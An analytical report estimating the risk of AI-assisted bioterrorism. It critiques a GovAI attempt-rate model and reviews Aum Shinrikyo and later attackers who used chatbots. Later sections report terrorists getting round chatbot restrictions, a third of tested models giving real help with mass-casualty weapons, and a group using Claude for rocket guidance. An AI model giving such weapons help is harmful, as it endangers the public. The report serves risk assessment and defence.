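The Maryland database contains 13 cases since 1993 of individuals pursuing biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Six or seven graduates in 30 years, out of about 21 million, is roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. This includes people who would never have wanted an epidemic, so Rose Hadshar, whose work Righetti uses, asked which past attackers would plausibly have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one. She estimated the equivalent of about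 2.5 cases since 1970, or about 0.002 per million graduates a year.

Comparisons with other violence give a wider range. Six commercial pilots deliberately crashed their aircraft with others on board between 1970 and 2024, a rate of about 0.3 per million pilots a year. The rate for American mass shootings is about 0.08 per million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is less than a tenth as common as either. He considers plots to assassinate American presidents the closest comparison and puts their rate at about 0.1 per million.

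The third method starts with beliefs. Righetti used the size of online communities devoted to misanthropy, the apocalypse and radical environmentalism to estimate that about 450,000 Americans hold views that, in their extreme form, might justify causing an epidemic. He assumed that 2 to 8% of them, or somewhat more, hold the extreme form, and used figures for jihadists, far-right extremists and environmental activists to estimate how often such people act. The resulting estimate is very low. The method leaves out anyone without an ideology, and some people in these communities are surely joking.

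The fourth source, a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, produced far higher estimates. The answers imply a rate of about 10 per million a year among people with biology doctorates. Combined with Righetti's other figures, that would mean serious attempts by biologists able to make a virus already happen about once every five years. Two respondents gave answers equivalent to one person in a thousand. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and treats the survey as an upper limit.

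| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | 0.01 | Close comparison |
| Plots against presidents | 0.1 | Close comparison |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower limit |
| Survey, science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper limit |
| Survey, biology doctorates | 1 to 100 | Upper limit |

The figure for presidential plots appears to be an arithmetic error. The main text of GovAI's report gives 32 plots per 400 million people a year, but an appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix must be right, because an average of 175 million American adults over almost 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, and dividing that by 32 plots gives one plot for every 400 million or so person-years. The rate is therefore about 0.0025 per million people a year, a fortieth of the figure in the table.

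The slip may have affected the final estimate. Righetti settled on 0.03 per million for science graduates, the geometric midpoint between 0.01 and 0.1. The geometric midpoint between 0.0025 and 0.01 is 0.005, a sixth as high. He set the number by judgement, so nobody else can tell how much the slip influenced it. The appendix also averages the evidence from incidents and beliefs to get about 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the rate in the main calculation.

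For people with biology doctorates, Righetti uses a rate of 0.3 per million, about the same as for pilots. This is hard to reconcile with his view that epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than murder-suicide by a pilot. Biologists may be more likely than other people to try, but they would have to keep working for months, whereas a pilot can act within minutes.

### From able people to a yearly risk

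In the model, for example, 20% of the 150,000 people with biology doctorates could make the virus, and 67% of those would get past the practical barriers, leaving about 20,100. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 attempts a year, or one every 166 years.

Righetti sets the two success rates at 1% and 33% for science graduates, and at 0.1% and 33% for everyone else. His summary table labels the practical success rates as the share of people caught or stopped, but his calculation uses them as the share who get through.

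In the AI scenario, the laboratory success rate rises to 40% for people with biology doctorates, 11% for science graduates and 1% for everyone else. The attempt rate also doubles for everyone without a biology doctorate, but the table's last column excludes that doubling.

| | Able people now | Attempts a year now | Able people with AI | Attempts a year with AI | With AI, attempt rates unchanged |
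|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,100 | 0.0060 | 40,200 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 0.0020 | 726,000 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Everyone else | 66,000 | 0.0007 | 660,000 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Total | 152,100 | 0.0087 | 1,426,200 | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | | 0.17% | | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Righetti's published results are somewhat lower: 89,000 able people and a 0.15% risk now, and 981,000 able people and a risk of about 1% with AI. These are medians from a simulation run 100,000 times, with each factor drawn at random from a range, so they need not match the product of the printed values. The printed values also vary within Righetti's report, where a later table gives a practical success rate of 26% for people without a biology doctorate. That rate would make the risks about 0.16% now and 1.1% with AI. The published medians are the right figures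 to quote as Righetti's conclusions, but multiplying the printed values is useful for checking what happens when one assumption changes.

Without the higher attempt rate, the risk with AI is about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about motive, which testing the model can't measure. Using 26% for practical success gives about 0.7%, so this conclusion holds whichever table is right.

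AI also changes who the likely attackers are. People with biology doctorates make up about 13% of those now capable of an attack but account for 70% of the attempts. In the AI scenario, their share of the attempts falls to about 18%, and science graduates account for most of the rest. The risk today therefore depends mainly on the motives of a small group of trained biologists, but with AI it depends much more on the motives of hundreds of thousands of newly capable graduates.

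Righetti also varied the factors for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million, more than 30 times his central estimate, kept them below 33,000. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000. A low attempt rate therefore prevents many more deaths when many people are able to attack.

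A further scenario adds an AI that can help find a virus likely to cause an epidemic. The number of able people stays the same, but Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The yearly risk rises only from about 1% to 1.3%, while expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. Most of the increase in deaths comes from the severity of the attacks, so it would occur even if the number of attackers never changed.

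### Attempts that nobody reports

A low count can mean that few people try, or that few attempts become public. Binder notes that START uses only open sources and does not interview investigators. Tin and colleagues point out that this biases the data towards countries with an established press and away from those whose governments restrict reporting. The Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, but only two others between 1990 and 2024. It seems unlikely that China had almost no cases in any other year.

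American data have gaps too. Local and state authorities do not have to report every ideologically motivated crime they stop, and police may choose not to publicise a case. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, which is more than 30 times the rate of public incidents.

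That estimate comes from conversations, so outsiders can't check it. Ricin may also be a poor guide to viruses, because someone can become interested in a poison without planning a months-long project. Even so, the estimate shows that the public record could miss most of the people who intend harm and take some step towards it.

Righetti applies his attempt rates only to people who could succeed. If the same rates held for everyone in his three groups, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic virus. Over 30 years that would be nearly 80 people, almost all of whom would fail. The database contains only 13 individuals who pursued any biological agent other than a toxin over roughly the same period. Either most attempts stay hidden, people who can't succeed seldom try, or the rates are too high.

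Hidden attempts would weaken the case that scarce motive explains the absence of attacks. They would not change the number of successful attacks so far, which is easier to observe. But if 30 times as many people have tried as the known cases show, the average attempt must have been 30 times less likely to succeed, so practical barriers must explain more of the absence. An AI that lowered those barriers could then help many more would-be attackers.

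### Bad years and quiet years

A yearly average also doesn't show how much terrorism changes over time. According to Binder, a few organisations caused most of the surges in CBRN attacks: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all the attacks were in or near an active insurgency. Since 2021, every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia.

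An attempt rate estimated from a quiet period would be much lower than one estimated from one of these surges. The surges came mostly from organised groups and involved mostly chemical weapons, so they don't show that lone attackers with viruses would also come in waves. But they make it risky to use the average of the past 30 years to forecast the next five.

Fifty years without an engineered epidemic would be fairly likely at either of Righetti's headline rates, with a 93% chance at 0.15% a year and a 61% chance at 1% a year.

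### How uncertain the results are

Righetti's 90% interval for the attempt rate among science graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100. His interval for the yearly risk of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% now, and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI. The two risk intervals overlap, although the same assumptions that make today's risk high would also raise the risk with AI.

Changing the attempt rate alone can turn the result from worrying to almost negligible. The table below repeats the simple multiplication with three attempt rates for science graduates. It scales the other groups' rates in proportion and keeps the doubling with AI.

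| Attempts per million science graduates a year | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (Righetti's main estimate) | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 0.005 (midpoint after correcting the presidential plots) | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 (average in the appendix) | 0.006% | 0.05% |

In the AI scenario, an epidemic would occur about every 70 years with the main estimate of the attempt rate, and about every 2,200 years with the lowest. AI multiplies the risk by eight in every row, because the original attempt rate cancels out of the comparison. Uncertainty about motive therefore has little effect on this multiplier, but it greatly affects whether the risk was large enough to worry about in the first place.

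Medians can also understate the risk. Expected harm depends on the mean, which a few very bad possibilities can pull well above the median. If the uncertainty is lognormal, as Righetti models many of his factors, his intervals imply a mean risk of about 0.35% a year now and 2.6% with AI, more than twice the medians. His medians of 2,000 and 14,000 expected deaths a year would correspond to means of roughly 8,000 and 58,000. These conversions are rough, but a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected deaths should care more about the means.

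Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and fill in the model themselves. The group's median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic was 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with AI. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These results are close to his own, but the reviewers had seen his reasoning and numbers first, which probably pulled their answers towards his.

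The larger survey is a more independent check on Righetti's estimates, because its respondents had not seen them. Their median estimate of the risk was about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% in a comparable AI scenario. These figures include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents, which Righetti left out, so they should be somewhat higher than his. The agreement is encouraging, although many respondents had given attempt rates that he considered absurdly high. They must have given attackers a lower chance of success than he did, or reached their overall figures without multiplying the parts.

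Among the six expert reviewers alone, the median estimate of the risk tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while Righetti thought AI would multiply the risk by seven. The six experts expected the number of able people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti expected. The 11 reviewers also disagreed about motive. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, partly because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. One reviewer pointed out that most bioterrorists in the historical record had not been trying to kill 10,000 people.

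## Aum Shinrikyo and others who sought mass deaths

Counts of attempts can't explain why the attempts did so little damage, but individual cases can help, especially the few in which somebody plainly wanted many deaths and also had money or skill. Something other than a lack of motive limited the harm in those cases, and it matters whether AI could remove that limit.

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the group's weapons programmes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Danzig is a former US Navy secretary, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the study.

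### From a yoga class to Armageddon

Aum began as a yoga studio, opened in Tokyo in 1984 by a nearly blind acupuncturist who had failed to get into university and who later took the name Shoko Asahara. As late as 1986 he preached against killing. He also preached that 30,000 people could prevent a coming catastrophe by giving up their families and possessions and joining his communes. By the end of 1989 Aum had about 4,000 members, but only 390 had done so.

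Asahara first promised to save the world. As that goal became less realistic, he promised to save only his own followers, and in the end he decided to hasten the catastrophe.

Aum's killings began with the cover-up of an accidental death. In 1988 a follower drowned during training. Aum was applying for legal recognition as a religion, so its leaders burned the body and told nobody. Early in 1989, on Asahara's orders, senior members strangled a friend of the dead man who knew what had happened and wanted to leave. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara taught that an enlightened person could kill someone for the victim's own good, to spare them a worse rebirth. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the leaders hesitated when they moved from killing individuals to attacking crowds, or from strangling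 to biological weapons.

In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament and spent about $7 million. Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He had already decided that a defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction, and he soon ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

The people who received such orders were well educated. Hideo Murai had been a researcher at Kobe Steel, and Fumihiro Joyu had worked for a month at Japan's space agency. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied viruses as a graduate student in Kyoto. Masami Tsuchiya, the group's best chemist, had a master's degree, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor.

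Amodei expects careers like these to restrain people who are able to kill on a large scale. These men gave up their careers, but they did so to seek enlightenment and only later came to kill. A survey of Japan for would-be mass murderers in 1987 would have missed all of them. Estimates that treat the wish to kill as a fixed trait of a few individuals omit people who develop it later, as these men did.

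Aum was also rich. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS project, writes in the commentary *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, some of it unwisely. Members travelled to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and Aum bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

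### The biological programme

Aum's first choice was botulinum toxin, because Murai had told Asahara that it was the strongest poison. In 1990 members brewed about 450 tonnes of liquid, by the CNAS estimate. They sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Asahara summoned his followers to a seminar on a remote southern island to escape the disaster. About 1,000 people came, and many of them gave up their old lives to join him.

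Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member had slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

The weapon failed, but the seminar recruited so many people for Aum that it made up for the failure. For a while Asahara pursued religion and violence at the same time. That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

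In 1992 Aum started again with anthrax. The following year members sprayed the product from the roof of their building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Some birds and pets may have died, though it is unclear what killed them. As far as anyone knows, no person fell ill, including several members who breathed the material in. Bleek thinks Aum probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

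### Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical programme went better. Asahara wanted sarin by the tonne, and about 100 followers worked on building and running a factory for it. The factory had repeated accidents and shut in December 1994 without reaching full production, but Aum made smaller amounts in its laboratory.

Even Aum, the group best known for wanting mass deaths, aimed most of its chemical attacks at personal enemies. Nakagawa later gave Danzig a list of these attacks with twelve entries between November 1993 and May 1995. In nine of them the target was a particular person, such as a rival religious leader, a hostile lawyer or a journalist. Bleek writes that these assassination attempts always failed, but one target, Tadahito Hamaguchi, died in December 1994.

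Aum's first attack to kill several people also began with a grudge. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute involving Aum. The judges survived, but seven residents died, and an eighth, left in a coma, died in 2008.

Aum had already destroyed its purer sarin for fear of discovery, so when its leaders learned that a police raid was near, they had a weaker batch made in a hurry. Members released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, and about 6,000 people went to hospital.

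Sources put the death toll of the Tokyo attack at 13 or 14 because one victim, a woman whom the gas had left bedridden, died of its effects 25 years later, in March 2020. Danzig and colleagues gave 13, which was correct in 2012, and some recent articles still repeat that figure. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives 20 deaths for Matsumoto and Tokyo together, but delayed deaths have brought that total to 22.

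Aum's biological weapons killed nobody, and its chemical weapons killed 23 people, including Hamaguchi. The lorry driver in Nice killed almost four times as many in one evening.

### Was ability the limit?

Aum's biological attacks did no harm, even though it had money, scientists and several years to work, and the police were remarkably passive. This suggests that a lack of ability held Aum back. If such a group failed, a lone attacker with a laptop seems unlikely to succeed.

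Danzig attributed much of the failure to a lack of practical skill. When the study came out, he said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas a trained chemist could follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire. The study compares biological production to a sport or a foreign language, which people learn only partly from books. Its rule of thumb is that a terrorist would need days to make a bomb, weeks to make a chemical weapon and months to make a biological one.

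Aum also got poor feedback on its biological work. Its chemists could tell fairly quickly whether they had made what they wanted, but Endo's team never really knew what it had produced, so nobody could say why an attack failed. Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. Neither the surviving witnesses nor the CNAS researchers have been able to determine which explanation is right.

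Bleek adds that any one of several problems could have caused the failure. Even with a dangerous strain, Aum would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and the crude spraying might still have harmed few outsiders.

Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a fruitless pursuit of biological weapons. Al-Qaeda's leaders later took similar warnings as a reason to pursue them.

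### Or would good advice have been enough?

The same history can also support the opposite conclusion, because many of Aum's mistakes look avoidable. Endo was trained as a virologist but ran a programme that used bacteria. According to Danzig and colleagues, he owed his rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising, which kept him in charge despite repeated failures. Members built their own equipment when they could have bought better. A competent outsider might have quickly pointed out these mistakes.

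The CNAS study describes a dilemma that any group like Aum would face, since keeping the work among trusted insiders protects the secret but cuts the group off from the skills it needs. Aum couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist as a company could, so it had to choose from its own believers. It did look outside for a Russian engineer with experience of making sarin, but failed to recruit one.

The shortage of outside advice that Danzig and his co-authors describe is the part of the Aum case that ought to worry people about AI, because a chatbot could relieve it. They were writing in 2012 and had no reason to consider that possibility. A secretive group could get a second opinion from a capable model without trusting a stranger, and an open-weight model running on the group's own computers would leave no record with a developer.

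Aum had good advice on an important question and overruled it, though. In April 1994 Tsuchiya protested that his superiors had chosen the worse of two ways to make sarin. Murai scolded him severely, and the group kept the worse method. Tsuchiya attributed this to his low rank. Asahara also demanded attacks at short notice, and since his followers took his orders for the will of a god, warnings from an AI model might have counted for no more than Tsuchiya's protest.

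How much an adviser could have helped the biological programme depends on how many obstacles it could lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group faces five independent obstacles and has a 20% chance of getting past each. It would get past all five about once in 3,000 tries. If the adviser raised one of those chances to 90%, the group would still succeed only about once in 700 tries. If it raised all five to 60%, the group would succeed about once in 13.

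Correcting a single blunder, such as the choice of Endo, would thus probably not have saved the programme. Help at every stage might have, and Amodei fears AI could provide that kind of help. The novices at Active Site had such help from 2025 AI, but it made no clear difference to their laboratory work. On the evidence so far, lack of ability explains Aum's biological failure better than bad advice does, although results with a better model could change that conclusion.

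### Police and persistence

The Tokyo attack killed 14 people rather than hundreds because the police left Aum too little time, not because Aum lacked skill or had bad advice. By then it had a capable chemist and a working method.

The police had not tried very hard to stop Aum. Investigators found an Aum badge in the Sakamoto family's flat and still let the group carry on. Yet each time Aum's leaders thought a raid was coming, they shut down, dismantled or threw away part of their weapons programme. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure never weakened Aum's wish for these weapons but badly disrupted its efforts to make them. The need for secrecy is one of the practical barriers to such attacks, and it probably saved more lives in Tokyo than any other barrier.

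Aum might not have kept failing for much longer. After every failure it tried again with a different agent or a new design, and Nakagawa believed that it would have achieved mass production of sarin within a few more years. The CNAS study compares the danger to Russian roulette, because each failed attempt gives false reassurance about the risk from the next.

The comparison to Russian roulette leaves out the odds, which nobody knows. In the three decades since 1995, no other non-state group has combined money, scientists and a desire to cause mass death as Aum did. The Islamic State came closest. This supports the view that motive is scarce, but only among organised groups.

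### What one cult cannot show

A single failure is weak evidence of how likely such groups are to succeed. If groups like Aum had an even chance of success, about half would still fail.

The testimony also has gaps. Prison rules forbade recording and limited interviews to 30 minutes, later extended to an hour. Endo, the most important witness on biology, would not talk to the researchers. After only a year of further questions, the second edition of the study withdrew the first edition's view that Aum had begun to mass-produce sarin. Researchers can now ask little more, because Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018, including Endo, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa.

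Aum's setting was also unusual, because Japanese police in the early 1990s gave religious groups wide freedom and worried little about terrorism. A similar group today would probably attract attention sooner. But Aum worked before cheap gene synthesis and modern genetic tools, and some of the steps that defeated Endo may be easier now. These changes affect the risk in opposite directions, and Aum's case doesn't show which has the larger effect.

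### Limited aims and crude results

Other attackers had some of what Aum had. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars in the nearby town of The Dalles. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The attack was a rehearsal for their leaders' plan to keep other residents from voting in a county election.

The Rajneeshees harmed far more people with biological agents than Aum did, despite having less money and fewer scientists. They succeeded because they needed only to make people ill, so they could use an agent that rarely kills. Their attack deliberately injured many people, but it is poor evidence that anyone in the commune wanted mass deaths. Health officials blamed careless food handlers for about a year, until Rajneesh publicly accused his own aides, which shows how easily a biological attack can pass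 for an ordinary outbreak.

Bruce Ivins, an American anthrax researcher, had the skill that Aum lacked. The FBI believed he sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, to revive interest in the anthrax vaccine he worked on. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin and others named the disease, which someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to do. His aims remain an inference because he killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins was capable of a much deadlier attack but did not want to carry one out.

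Al-Qaeda clearly wanted mass deaths. Before 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sketched a bomb for him. That November, bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda already had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, which was almost certainly false. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch attacked with chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not.

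The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and had far greater resources than Aum. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. The high barriers that Bergen cites must explain part of this, especially for a group under constant air attack. But the Islamic State could also attack effectively with guns, car bombs and sympathisers driving lorries, so it may have had little need for better chemical weapons. Nobody can tell how much each factor mattered without knowing how much effort the group put into chemical weapons.

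In the most recent of these cases, Indian police arrested a doctor in Gujarat in 2025 with the raw material for ricin. Militants in Britain in 2003 and Germany in 2018 tried to make ricin too, but none of them used it. The police stopped the doctor so early that there is almost no evidence of whether he could have succeeded or how many people he hoped to kill.

### Attackers who used AI

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself moments before the explosion, which left seven bystanders with minor injuries. Local police said he had consulted ChatGPT while preparing, and that they knew of no earlier case like it in the United States. He wrote in his notes that the explosion was a wake-up call for the country and not terrorism. Nothing in the notes suggests he wanted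 to kill a crowd, and because of his military training he needed a chatbot's help less than most people would.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May is harder to classify. Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, died in the explosion and injured four people. According to the FBI, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He believed that life was not worth having and that nobody should have children. Someone with a more extreme form of these beliefs might think they justified an epidemic. Yet Bartkus bombed a single building on a Saturday, when it had no patients. Either he didn't take his beliefs that far, or he settled for an attack he could carry out alone.

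Boko Haram has killed on a large scale. Juelich's study of its former members, published in July 2026, found that Islamic State members had come to train the group in using AI, but that the group used it only for conventional attacks. Boko Haram is fighting for territory and wants to rule the people who live there, so it has little use for a disease that would spread among them. It already has bombs, people who know how to use them and regular opportunities to test any improvement.

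A group in northern Yemen shows how useful that sort of testing can be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and also had plans for missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. These were people with violent aims using a model as the outside expert that Aum could not find. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

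The most systematic list of terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI is in *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague. The paper counts at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 and looks closely at twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped. It leaves out the much more common use of AI for propaganda. One recent suspect is a teenager in Montreal, whom police arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Such an attack can kill a dozen people or more, but its death toll would still be on the scale of a shooting.

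Eleven plots in 22 months is about six a year, across two continents with more than a billion people. The real number must be higher, because the list includes only cases in which investigators found and disclosed the use of AI. Still, the count offers little support for the idea that many people wanted to commit mass murder and lacked only instruction.

Safeguards are unlikely to explain why these people kept to bombs and other familiar weapons, since a determined person could probably have found a model that would discuss something worse. ICCT reads the Boko Haram study as proof that terrorist groups can easily get round chatbots' restrictions. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 models, and Bergen reports that a third of them gave real assistance with making such a weapon or planning an attack.

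Safeguards still matter. Anthropic has filtered biological questions since May 2025, but by September 2026 it had only recently launched new filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Someone who tried both subjects on the same model would have found it easier to get help with bombs. However, the public accounts of the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks mention research into explosives and nothing about biology. These attackers more likely chose explosives because they wanted an attack they could carry out with materials they could get, against a target they had already chosen.

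### Scientists whose aims nobody knows

The September report from Anthropic also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, including work on dangerous viruses and toxins. All of them reached Claude from places where the company offers no service, some belonged to state-backed programmes, and in one case a military institute was to host the work. Anthropic withheld the names, countries and agents, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Volz's *New York Times* article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, likewise reports that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, although the headline suggests more than anyone has established. The scientists hid who they were, but anyone in an unsupported country must do that to use Claude, so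 the concealment is weak evidence of harmful intent. The same work could also lead to vaccines or painkillers, and when Anthropic checked a month of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme thought their work was basic or defensive, because nobody had told them its purpose. These scientists therefore can't be counted as motivated attackers, and if there was any harmful intent, it may have been a government's.

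### The cases side by side

The table covers the main cases. The entries on motive are judgements from public evidence.

| Case | Wish for mass deaths | Ability | Means chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | No sign; they wanted voters too ill to vote | Modest but sufficient | Food poisoning | 751 ill, no deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Yes, alongside personal grudges | Great wealth and trained scientists, but little skill with bacteria | Biological agents, sarin and other chemicals | No known deaths from biological weapons, 23 from chemical ones |
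| Bruce Ivins, 2001 | Probably not | Leading expert with a specialist laboratory | Anthrax letters | 5 dead, 17 others infected |
| Al-Qaeda and its Iraqi branch | Yes | Money and patience, few specialists | Aircraft and bombs; some chlorine | Thousands dead, but hardly any from chemicals |
| Islamic State | Yes | Territory, taxes and some 30,000 fighters | Guns, bombs and vehicles; crude chemical weapons | Thousands dead, mostly from conventional weapons |
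| Gujarat arrest, 2025 | Unclear | Medical training | Ricin, not yet made | Arrest before any attack |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | No sign | Military training, with AI | Vehicle explosion | Attacker dead, 7 slightly hurt |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Unclear | Working largely alone, with AI | Bomb | Attacker dead, 4 hurt |
| Boko Haram members | Yes, as part of a war for territory | Experienced armed group, with AI | Explosives and conventional attacks | Better bombs and tactics, by their own account |
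| Yemen rocket group, 2026 | Unclear | Engineering skill, with AI | Guided rocket | Apparently failed test |
| Scientists in Anthropic's report | Unknown | Professional researchers, with AI | No known weapon | No known harm |

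## What evidence could tell the explanations apart

Every proposed explanation fits the fact that no known AI-enabled mass-casualty attack has happened. A short calculation with GovAI's estimates shows that this fact is also much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Eighteen quiet months

GovAI's median estimates of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic are 0.15% now and 1.05% with AI coaching. The chance of no such epidemic in 18 months is about 99.8% at the lower rate and about 98.4% at the higher rate.

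The ratio of those two chances is about 1.01, so the quiet period favours the lower rate by about 1%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a 50.3% probability. The quiet would have to last about 120 years for the ratio to reach three, which is still only moderate evidence. It would have to last about nine years even at the top of GovAI's ranges, 1.4% now and 12.75% with AI.

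The example covers only lone attackers, epidemics and models without safeguards. Smaller attacks should be more common, so 18 months without one is better evidence about them. Working safeguards would bring the two rates closer together, so telling them apart would take even longer.

### Where the predictions differ

Attempts are more useful evidence than successes because there must be more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world sees one serious attempt a year if motive is scarce and five if it is not. A count of attempts could then tell the explanations apart in 18 months, which a count of epidemics could not do in a century. The chance of at most one attempt in 18 months is 56% in the first case and 0.5% in the second, a ratio of more than 100.

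Many plots, however, never become public. If outsiders learn of only one attempt in ten, the two chances become 99% and 83%, and their ratio falls to 1.2. Police and intelligence agencies know of more plots, so they are much better placed to settle the question than anyone who relies on news reports.

The explanations also make different predictions about what happens to people who do try.

| Explanation | Attempts | What becomes of them | After capable open-weight models appear |
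|---|---|---|---|
| Few motivated attackers | Few of any kind, with or without AI | Too few to show a pattern | Little change |
| Thresholds set too low | Some, with AI in use | They fail because the model's help was poor | Little change |
| Practical barriers | Some, with AI in use | They fail despite good advice | Little change until equipment is easier to get |
| Working safeguards | Some, starting with requests to a chatbot | The model refuses or a filter blocks the exchange | Attackers switch models, and attempts rise |
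| Too little time | Some already under way | Arrests, failures or attacks in the next few years | A further delay, then a rise |

Attempts may be rare because few people want to cause mass harm, or because people rarely try things they expect to fail at. The trend in attempts as models improve is better evidence than the low number alone. If attempts stay rare, a shortage of motive becomes the better explanation, but if they rise with the quality of the help models give, difficulty was holding people back.

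To tell whether a suspect failed because of poor advice or practical barriers, investigators would have to compare the suspect's conversations with the model against what the suspect then did, much as Rodriguez and colleagues compared transcripts with laboratory notebooks. If the advice was no better than a search engine's, that would mean the companies' tests had overrated the model. Sound advice followed by a failure to get equipment, or by a tip-off to the police, would point to practical barriers. The known plots involving chatbots can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because the plotters chose bombs and other familiar weapons.

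The best evidence on safeguards is in the developers' own records. Anthropic's September report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from fraud to biology. The five biology cases all involved working scientists. According to Volz, in one case from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. If filters were blocking large numbers of would-be mass murderers, we might expect at least one to appear among these cases.

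That slightly favours scarce motive, but the case studies are a selection, so they don't show how many such users there are. Anthropic also acted voluntarily, as the physician Céline Gounder stresses in *Anthropic report* (2026), so other developers may not look for such users or publish what they find.

Even a full count of refusals would not show how many people wanted to cause harm, because a million refusals could come almost entirely from students and researchers. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models handle risky biology questions, warns that broad filters may block legitimate scientific queries. It would be more useful to count the people who expressed a wish to cause harm, asked for relevant help and came back after a refusal.

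### Cybercrime, where motive is plentiful

Cybercrime can help tell the explanations apart because many people are willing to commit it. The FBI received more than a million cybercrime complaints in 2025. If AI hasn't led to biological attacks because few people want to carry them out, it should have visibly changed cybercrime. If the reason is instead that test scores overstate how much the models help in practice, cybercrime should look much as it did before, however many criminals use them.

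In 2026, the FBI gave AI its own section in its annual report on internet crime for the first time. The bureau logged 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

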